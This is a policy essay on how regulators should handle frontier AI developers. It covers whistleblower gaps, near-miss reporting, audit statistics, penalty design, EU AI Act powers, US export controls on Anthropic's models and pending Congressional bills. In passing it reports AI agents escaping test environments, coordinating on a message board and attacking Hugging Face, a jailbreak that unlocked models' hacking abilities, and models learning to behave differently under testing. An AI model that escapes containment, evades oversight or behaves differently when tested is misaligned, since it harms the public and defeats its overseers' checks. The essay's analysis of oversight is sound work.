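Trade-secret law has a similar gap. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people can give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would cover an engineer who sent the attorney general test logs showing that a company had broken its framework. The engineer would have much less assurance of protection if the logs showed something alarming but legal, as in most of the incidents of 2026.

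Legislators could close much of this gap by protecting good-faith reports of any serious loss of control, whether or not it broke a law. They could also let employees speak to a company's appointed auditor on the same terms as to the attorney general. Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping model weights and training methods secret, so the protection could cover only reports to people who must keep the information confidential.

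### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their landing clearance, and the plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots. OpenAI's first recorded warning came about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and it also didn't reach the people who needed it.

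The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports in 1976. Its analysts remove identifying details and send out warnings about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid an FAA penalty, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. The system has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year.

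AI regulators could copy the separation between learning and punishment. Engineers and developers would report near misses to a technical body with no enforcement powers, while serious incidents would still go to the regulator. The body would need enough staff to sort the reports. It could not use the number of reports to measure how often things go wrong, because people choose whether to report.

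Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. An unnamed report is hard to trace among hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an account of one unusual escape could identify the company. The body could therefore send all developers a technical warning within days, describing only the flaw and the fix, and withhold the account of the incident until it could publish several similar cases together.

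## How a regulator should judge a finding and choose a penalty

An auditor's report is evidence, and a regulator has to decide how far to believe it. If an auditor suspects that a developer released a model without finishing its weapons test, the auditor may have misread the logs, or the developer may have lied. The regulator needs to find out which before choosing a penalty, but may have little time if the model is dangerous.

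### How often an alarming finding is wrong

Some illustrative numbers show the problem (nobody knows the real ones for AI). Suppose 5% of releases involve a serious breach, an audit catches 80% of them, and it wrongly flags 10% of sound releases. Out of 1,000 releases, the audit would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious breach | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound release | 95 | 855 | 950 |
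| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged releases, about 30%, involve a breach. A regulator that fined the developer of every flagged release would be wrong about 70% of the time. Breaches are rare, so false alarms outnumber them, as they did with the probes for deception.

The audit is still useful because a flag is eight times as likely after a breach as after a sound release (80% against 10%). A flag therefore multiplies the odds of a breach by eight, from 1:19 to 8:19. A second flag from an equally accurate check would multiply the odds by eight again, to 64:19, or a 77% chance. If the second check found nothing, the chance would fall to about 9%.

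This is why a regulator often responds first by demanding evidence, such as test logs and the record of who approved the release, and by ordering the developer to keep every relevant file. The arithmetic holds only if the second check is independent, because the same auditor rereading the same logs will probably repeat any mistake.

Some findings don't need this caution. If the company's own records show that the release came a week before the test ended, there is little doubt about what happened, and the regulator can go straight to asking why.

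After the Hugging Face attack, several states began by asking questions. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

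In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A regulator can reasonably become more suspicious of a company that withholds records, but only a little, because lawyers tend to advise a company facing several lawsuits to say as little as possible. The Associated Press reported that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users.

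### When to act before confirmation

While the regulator waits for evidence, customers go on using the model. Let *q* be the chance that the breach is real, *H* the harm that a pause would be expected to prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the pause. Pausing at once is worthwhile when

*q* × *H* > *C*.

For a flagged release in the example, *q* is about 0.3, so *H* must be at least 3.4 times *C*. Suppose a two-week pause would cost the developer and its customers $10 million. If a real breach carried a 1% chance of an attack causing $5 billion in damage during those two weeks, *H* would be $50 million. The regulator should then ask for a pause, even though the finding is probably wrong. If the breach were a summary missing from a transparency report, *H* would be close to zero and the regulator could wait.

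The estimates would be much rougher in practice. *H* includes only harm that a pause can prevent, and taking the public version offline may prevent little if thieves have already copied the model's weights. A pause is also easier to justify than a fine on the same evidence, because the regulator can lift it within days and need not accuse anyone. The regulator would still need the legal power to order one.

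### Mistake, neglect, deception or surprise

Once a regulator is confident that something went wrong, it has to establish how. The weapons test could have failed to protect the public in at least four ways:

| What happened | Evidence that would show it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest mistake:** a software fault marked an unfinished test as complete | The fault is in the logs, and staff corrected the record as soon as they noticed | Finish the test, repair the software, small fine or none |
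| **Neglected duty:** managers ignored reminders that the test was behind schedule | Unanswered warnings, too few testers, the same lapse on earlier models | A fine, a deadline for repairs and an outside check that they worked |
| **Deliberate deception:** an executive knew the test was unfinished and announced that the model had passed | Messages that contradict the announcement, altered or deleted files | A heavy fine, surrender of profits and, where the law allows, action against individuals |
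| **Unforeseen failure:** the model passed a sound test, then helped someone in a way no tester had thought of | Complete records of a test that experts considered adequate at the time | Change the test and warn other developers, with no punishment unless the company hides the problem |

The regulator should base the speed of its response on the danger, and the severity of the penalty on how much the developer is to blame. It should assess these separately because a developer can leave a dangerous model on sale through an honest mistake, or lie about a test that the model would have passed anyway.

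The laws only partly reflect this. In California, New York and Illinois, the fine depends on the "severity" of the violation, which the penalty clauses don't define. California's and Illinois's good-faith exceptions cover false statements but not failure to follow the framework, so a developer that broke its framework by honest mistake would have to rely on the attorney general or the court for leniency. New York's clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible for the harm.

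EU law is more explicit about fault. *Article 101* of the AI Act allows a fine only if the developer acted "intentionally or negligently", so an honest mistake that even a careful company would have made should not bring one. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice.

California's case against OpenAI depends largely on which of these descriptions fits. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has called the attack unprecedented and a "warning shot", according to the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times. Its staff had noticed warning signs from May, so it would be hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen trouble. But if its incident-response leaders missed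 the significance of the agents' message board, as OpenAI says, that suggests neglect more than deception.

The state also alleges deception. According to Xinhua, the state claims that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more losses of control. OpenAI could have concealed the rest, or it could have used a narrower definition in public. To determine which, a court would want the list of incidents, the definition behind each count and any messages about which incidents to leave out.

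OpenAI also complains that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. If all the labs struggle to contain their agents, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. But a problem every lab knows about is foreseeable, and a developer whose agents escape in 2027 will have much less of an excuse.

### Persuasion first, with a severe sanction in reserve

The best-known theory of how to match a response to a company's behaviour is responsive regulation, developed by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. In *Responsive Regulation*, they observe that American business regulation is often ineffective despite being more adversarial than in other countries, and propose combining persuasion with sanctions.

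A regulator's options can be pictured as a pyramid. The wide base is advice and persuasion, which the regulator uses most often. Warnings are the next level, followed by fines, and the narrow top is a sanction severe enough to threaten the business. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company doesn't correct itself and comes back down once it does. *Responsive regulation*, an overview on Braithwaite's website, explains that companies cooperate with advice and persuasion because they know the regulator can escalate.

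For the unfinished weapons test, the regulator might first ask the developer to complete it within a week. If the developer stalled, the regulator could publish the request, then require a repair plan that an outside auditor would check, then seek a fine. The most severe step might be a court order restricting the model.

Intermediate penalties matter as much as the most severe one. Braithwaite argues in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that regulators can "speak softly when they carry big sticks", provided they also have a range of milder sanctions. If a regulator's only sanction were to close the company, its threat to punish a late report would not be credible.

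The pyramid is popular with regulators, but gradual escalation has proved difficult. One objection is that starting with persuasion is reckless when the first failure could be a catastrophe. Braithwaite describes starting low as a presumption, so a regulator can start higher up when the danger is grave, as the calculation above implies it should.

Quiet persuasion might also turn into collusion, especially when there are only a few companies to regulate. Braithwaite accepts this danger and argues that a third party has to take part, because money will otherwise corrupt dealings between a regulator and a business. For AI, the regulator could share its requests and the company's answers with outside evaluators or public-interest groups, with sensitive details removed.

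The approach also requires staff and judgement. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) ask what the pyramid and its alternatives offer regulators who face practical problems of detection and enforcement. They cite a government department that was too inflexible to move its inspectors to where it needed them. An AI regulator with few experts might be unable to tell whether a company had really corrected itself. Fixed deadlines would help, because a developer could otherwise negotiate at each step until the model was obsolete.

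A harsher maximum sanction doesn't always help either. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research in which non-violent resistance to governments succeeded twice as often as armed struggle, and rejects the "big gun" idea as a general theory of social action. Armed struggle is very different from withdrawing a chatbot, so this evidence doesn't count for much against strong sanctions on companies. A more practical worry is that a state may not dare to use its strongest sanction. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

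The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for a legal right to at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That would be fair for a minor violation, such as a broken link on a website, but it would also let a developer skip a safety test, release the model, and run the test only if someone noticed.

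### Volkswagen, from road test to guilty plea

Volkswagen's emissions scandal shows the strengths and dangers of escalating gradually. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from diesel cars driven on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed the official laboratory test.

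Regulators in California and at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen to explain. The company blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, which could have been true. In December 2014 it offered to recall about 500,000 cars for a software update. California tested updated cars the following spring and found that they were still well over the limit.

The regulators then threatened not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models for sale. On 3 September 2015, about sixteen months after the researchers published their results, the company admitted that its software detected official tests and turned the pollution controls up only during them. Later that month the EPA issued a public notice of violation. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

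By then Volkswagen was clearly deceiving regulators. It later admitted that employees had used the recall to make the software better at recognising tests, while telling regulators that the update would reduce emissions. Employees had also deleted thousands of documents. In 2016 the company agreed to a civil settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars and offset the pollution. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three crimes, paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties and accepted an independent monitor for three years. US courts sent two of its employees to prison.

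The threat at the top of the pyramid worked after persuasion had failed, but by then the company had had more than a year to get better at hiding what it was doing. An AI regulator could reduce that danger by requiring the developer to preserve its records from the start and by setting a date for moving to the next step.

The comparison between Volkswagen and AI developers is weaker on intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that detected tests, so finding that code came close to proving fraud. A language model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company wanting it to. A regulator that finds a gap between test results and real use should therefore investigate what the developer knew, rather than treat the gap itself as proof that the developer lied.

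### What a fine has to exceed

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic arithmetic of deterrence in 1968. If a company gains *G* from a breach and expects to pay a fine *F* with probability *p*, the fine deters it only when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by releasing a model a month early, before its weapons test is finished. An audit has an 80% chance of catching this, the regulator pursues half of the cases it hears about, and it wins half of those. The chance of a fine, *p*, is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, so the fine would have to exceed $100 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

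The maximum fines differ enormously. The last row below assumes a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion:

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | The same |
| In an earlier version | $10 million | $10 million, then $30 million | | |
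| Who decides | A court, if the attorney general sues | The same | The same | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| Expected first fine if *p* is 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $60 million |

In the example, the state fines would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught. A million dollars is less than an hour of the developer's revenue, and only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. The EU maximum of $300 million would deter the early release if *p* were above about 7%. But the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, and if it imposed a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would fall to $6 million and the early release would be profitable.

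Both American reductions came during negotiations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York cut its maximum fines to a tenth, and the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the resulting stakes "modest". The business groups in California still objected that $1 million was excessive for a possible paperwork error. Their objection is reasonable for minor errors, but the law already ties the amount to severity, and a cap has to be high enough for the worst violations.

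Illinois also sets a weak first penalty for large developers that fail to get their annual audit. The fine is at most $1 million, while Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost at least that much. The compliance audit that Illinois requires may be cheaper, though, and a second failure could bring a $3 million fine.

The penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must still report critical safety incidents, but it faces no fine under those clauses if it doesn't.

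How a court counts violations may matter more than the cap. The state laws don't specify whether ten false statements about one model are one violation or ten. In Illinois, ten violations could bring a maximum of $28 million if the court treated the last nine as "subsequent" violations. Volkswagen faced a maximum of $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 480,000 cars in the EPA's first notice.

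California's suit against OpenAI uses this kind of arithmetic. Xinhua reports that it seeks $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each of two defendants, so 200 violations by each would match the SB 53 cap. It also seeks restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. Taking away the profits removes *G* from the calculation, which deters a company more reliably than a fine set by guessing how much would outweigh them.

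A regulator also has to make it less expensive for a developer to confess a violation than to hide it. A developer that has already broken the rules will compare the fine for confessing with the fine for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If fines are capped at $1 million and that chance is 20%, confessing makes financial sense only if it costs less than $200,000. A higher cap would let the regulator offer a generous discount for confessing and still impose a meaningful fine.

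### What the sum leaves out

A fine is often a small part of what a breach costs. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two days, before anyone had fined it. A frontier developer that lied about safety could lose business customers, investors and staff. This market penalty works best when the public can understand the breach and buyers can switch to another company. It does little when several developers have the same problem, or when customers mainly want the most capable model.

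Legal liability can also exceed the fine. The three state laws give private individuals no right to sue for violations, but they leave other claims available, so the victim of a cyberattack could still sue for negligence. A regulator's finding could help the victim's case by showing what the company knew. But the victim would have to trace the harm to one developer's model, which may be difficult after an attack by anonymous agents.

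Insurance can strengthen or weaken deterrence. An insurer that charged careful developers less would reward good practice before anything went wrong, and might insist on audits. But if it charged everyone the same, developers would have less reason to be careful, because the insurer would pay for part of the damage. Insurers have few past cases to help them price a rare disaster, and policies often exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

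A company that expects to deal with the same regulator for years has reason to protect its reputation with that regulator, since a second violation will look less like an accident. However, raising the fine from $1 million to $3 million for a repeat violation is too small an increase to matter to a company that gains $20 million each time. The regulator would need to respond to repeated violations with closer supervision as well as larger fines.

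The company's expected fine may also matter little to the person making the decision. An executive who earns a bonus for an early launch may have left by the time the company pays. Boards can tie pay to safety duties or recover bonuses after a breach. The prison sentences for Volkswagen employees probably got the attention of managers at other companies in a way that a corporate fine could not.

No fine can undo some kinds of harm. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution from Volkswagen's American cars would cause about 60 early deaths, none of which the settlement could reverse. An AI-assisted biological attack could kill far more people and do more damage than the developer could pay for. A company with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, whether it causes $50 billion in damage or $500 billion, so a larger penalty adds no deterrence. For risks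 of that size, a regulator has to be able to stop the breach before the harm occurs.

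## Powers to investigate a developer and restrict or withdraw a model

The European Commission can require a developer to take a model off the EU market. No US federal statute explicitly gives an official that power, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved something similar with export controls, and two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide. State officials have fewer powers. The three state laws rely mainly on fines, and California has had to ask a court to order changes at OpenAI.

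### What Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act allow

Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Three articles set out its main powers over general-purpose models, and it would normally use these powers in order.

Under **Article 91**, the Commission can request the documents that a developer must keep about how it trained and tested a model, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. The Commission must explain the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can also prompt a request.

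Under **Article 92** the AI Office can test the model itself, or appoint outside experts to do so. It can do this if it can't tell from the documents whether the developer complied, or to investigate a serious risk, for instance after a warning from the scientific panel. The developer must provide access through an API (the connection that customers' software uses) or by other technical means, "including source code". That could include gray-box or white-box access, but the article doesn't mention model weights, and a developer might well contest a request for them.

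Under **Article 93**, the Commission can tell a developer to meet its duties, to reduce a risk that testing has shown to be a serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. The two have much the same effect for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, but very different effects for a model that people have downloaded.

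The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request under the article, even though the word "request" sounds optional. If a developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Before taking a measure, the Commission normally has to give the developer at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example had sold its model in the EU with the weapons test half finished. The Commission would first ask for the test logs. If they were inconclusive, the AI Office could run its own weapons test, and if the model gave dangerous help, the Commission could require stronger safeguards or suspend sales until they were ready. A cooperative developer might finish this process in a few weeks, but one that took all the time each deadline allowed could probably prolong it until it had replaced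 the model anyway.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

So far the Commission has only asked questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, met the scientific panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss the summer's break-outs. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

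The Commission also wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. It sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

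The companies' best defence may be the AI Act's exemption for research and testing, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the EU would not apply its rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack.

This aim is sensible but hard to find in the Act's text. The exemption ends when a company puts a model on the market, which did not happen here. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase seems to mean deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape fits it poorly.

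A better argument, described by KultureGeek, is that Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks that come from developing them, as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI might reply that Article 55 applies only to models that it sells. That reply would not work for GPT-5.6 Sol if the model was already on the EU market in July, but Sol played only a small part in the attack.

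Even if the Commission wins the argument, withdrawal would be the wrong remedy because the research model never reached the market. Requiring the companies to isolate test environments properly, or to let an outside expert inspect them before the next hacking test, would do more good. The Commission could achieve this fastest by accepting binding commitments from both companies, which would also avoid a long court case over the exemption.

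### Why Anthropic took two models offline in June

The American government acted much faster, using a law written for a different purpose. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that tells a single company it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement applied everywhere, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

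Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic switched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

The government did not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said officials were worried about reported "jailbreaks", or ways of getting around its safeguards. Mayer Brown, citing press reports, adds that an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found one. The jailbreak gave the researchers access to the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit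 them. More broadly, Washington feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia would use such models.

The letter relied on two legal provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence in certain countries.

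Mayer Brown calls the use of both novel, for several reasons. The department had never before treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. Finally, the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered all foreign nationals, whatever their country or reason for using Fable 5.

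Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Such cases are hard to bring because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so a company can't simply argue that the decision was unreasonable.

### The way back to release

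On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to DW.

It is unclear what Anthropic had to do to get the export controls lifted. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government acted after the company added safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* adds that nobody had explained which changes or assurances were decisive. Another developer whose model had a similar flaw could therefore learn little from the case about what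 fix would satisfy the government.

Italy handled a comparable case more openly in 2023. Its data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT used personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service there at the end of March. In April the authority published a list of changes it wanted and a deadline. OpenAI made enough of the changes for the service to return after four weeks. A government can't publish the details of a jailbreak in the same way, but it could publish the test a model has to pass, such as resisting a given number of hours of attack by named experts.

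OpenAI avoided an order of its own by cooperating first. It showed GPT-5.6 to the government before release. At the government's request, it initially offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. In the announcement quoted by Mayer Brown, the company called this a "short-term step" toward wider release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models.

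### Whether this amounts to licensing

Requiring a developer to get the government's permission before it can serve customers is, in effect, licensing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later Anthropic needed such permission. The request to OpenAI was formally voluntary, but it came while a competitor's best models were offline, which OpenAI could hardly ignore. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that one pending bill, which would require approval for every advanced model, would formalise what the administration already does.

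Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter worried developers and their customers about how readily the government might intervene. Companies had to guess what the government would do, whereas an official licensing system would at least have given them published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal.

The government argues that it faced a specific danger and used the powers it had. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services. It also offers a narrower reading of the letter, in which the department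 was trying to control these models' offensive abilities rather than claim power over AI models in general. The episode lasted less than three weeks, which is quick for a regulator.

The case for a pause looks stronger than the case for the order that led to it. If a jailbreak opened the models' full hacking abilities to anyone who knew the method, a short suspension could easily have been justified. But an American criminal could have used the same method as a foreign spy. The order dealt with the danger only because Anthropic couldn't check passports and so couldn't carry it out as written. If it had been able to, it could have complied and still left the flaw open to everyone in the United States.

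### The bills before Congress

Several bills would replace this improvisation with a statute. None had become law by early December 2026:

| Bill | Who evaluates | When the government could stop a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, original (July) | Auditors hired by large developers, and licensed IVOs for the largest | When there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Blocks new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
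| FRONTIER Act, revised (November) | Licensed IVOs | When a model is dangerous | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act (December) | IVOs | Before release, by withholding approval | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff working inside the companies | Before release if a model seems unacceptably dangerous, or by emergency order | Stronger state laws survive |
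| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | No evaluator, but developers report incidents to Homeland Security | After a reportable incident | Its sponsor opposes overriding stronger state laws |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act, which borrows much of its audit clause from Illinois, with some improvements. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give auditors access to staff and systems as well as documents. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed IVO. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not withhold a bad report.

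The IVO would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is hard to judge, and it may be the wrong test, because a model that was extremely useful to paying customers could pass even if it exposed everyone else to considerable danger. But the bill gives IVOs a reason to be strict. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

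Under a bill described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definitions may make that threshold lower than it sounds. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or enormous damage, and it becomes imminent when it is "present or impending". Read literally, the risk has to be present, not the disaster. A secretary could argue that any model able to help with a biological weapon poses such a risk as long as it is on sale. Congress could avoid that dispute by stating how likely the harm has to be, and how soon.

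Industry's main interest in the original bill was its effect on the states. The bill would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" in three areas, but left alone their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI and their protections for children, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, praised the uniform standards the bill would bring. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's revised version makes the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

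Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Act is the clearest case of licensing in the table because developers would need approval to release an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard and said the law should require every developer to have them.

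Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the new bills. Government evaluators would test models before the company used them internally and before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the emergency power is for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". One of the three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican.

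The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, but it probably would not have covered that attack. A reportable incident must happen outside structured testing, and the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Removing the testing exception would be a simple fix.

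### When the powers would start, and how to challenge them

Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. The original FRONTIER Act allows a year before the first frameworks and audits, and its IVO reviews need not begin until a year after the government licenses a suitable IVO. The Kill Switch Act would require rules within 90 days.

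These delays are partly unavoidable, since somebody has to write the standards and hire the evaluators. But a power to stop a model needs much less preparation than a system for testing every model, so it makes sense for the emergency power to start first. Until that testing system is running, the secretary would have to rely on evidence from CAISI's voluntary tests, outside evaluators and the companies themselves.

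A developer also needs a way to contest a mistaken order. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process". American companies can ask a federal court to decide whether an ordinary agency decision was lawful and reasonable, unless Congress has ruled that out. It is harder to decide whether the model should stay offline during the case. If it does, a wrongly accused developer may win only after its model is obsolete, but if filing an appeal is enough to bring the model back, every developer will have a reason to appeal. A judge could hear a short, confidential version of the evidence within days and decide only whether the suspension should continue, leaving the full dispute for later.

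No bill will easily become law. Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House but well short of the two-thirds majority needed in each chamber to override a veto. In September Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for a slowdown and described the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax".

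### Approval before release, or audits afterwards

Licensing can stop a dangerous model before anyone outside the company uses it, which no annual audit can do. It also makes the developer show that a model is acceptable, whereas an auditor or prosecutor has to find something wrong. That is a considerable advantage for harms too large for any company to pay for.

The effect of a requirement for approval depends heavily on how many people the government can hire. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose five developers each release four models a year and every review takes 30 days. On average, fewer than two reviews would be under way at a time. If every substantial change to a model also needed a review, and each developer made one a month, the average would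 rise to about five, with more in a busy season. The institute also suggests that with so few developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler addresses the overload by setting a deadline for reviews. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, even if the model had not been tested.

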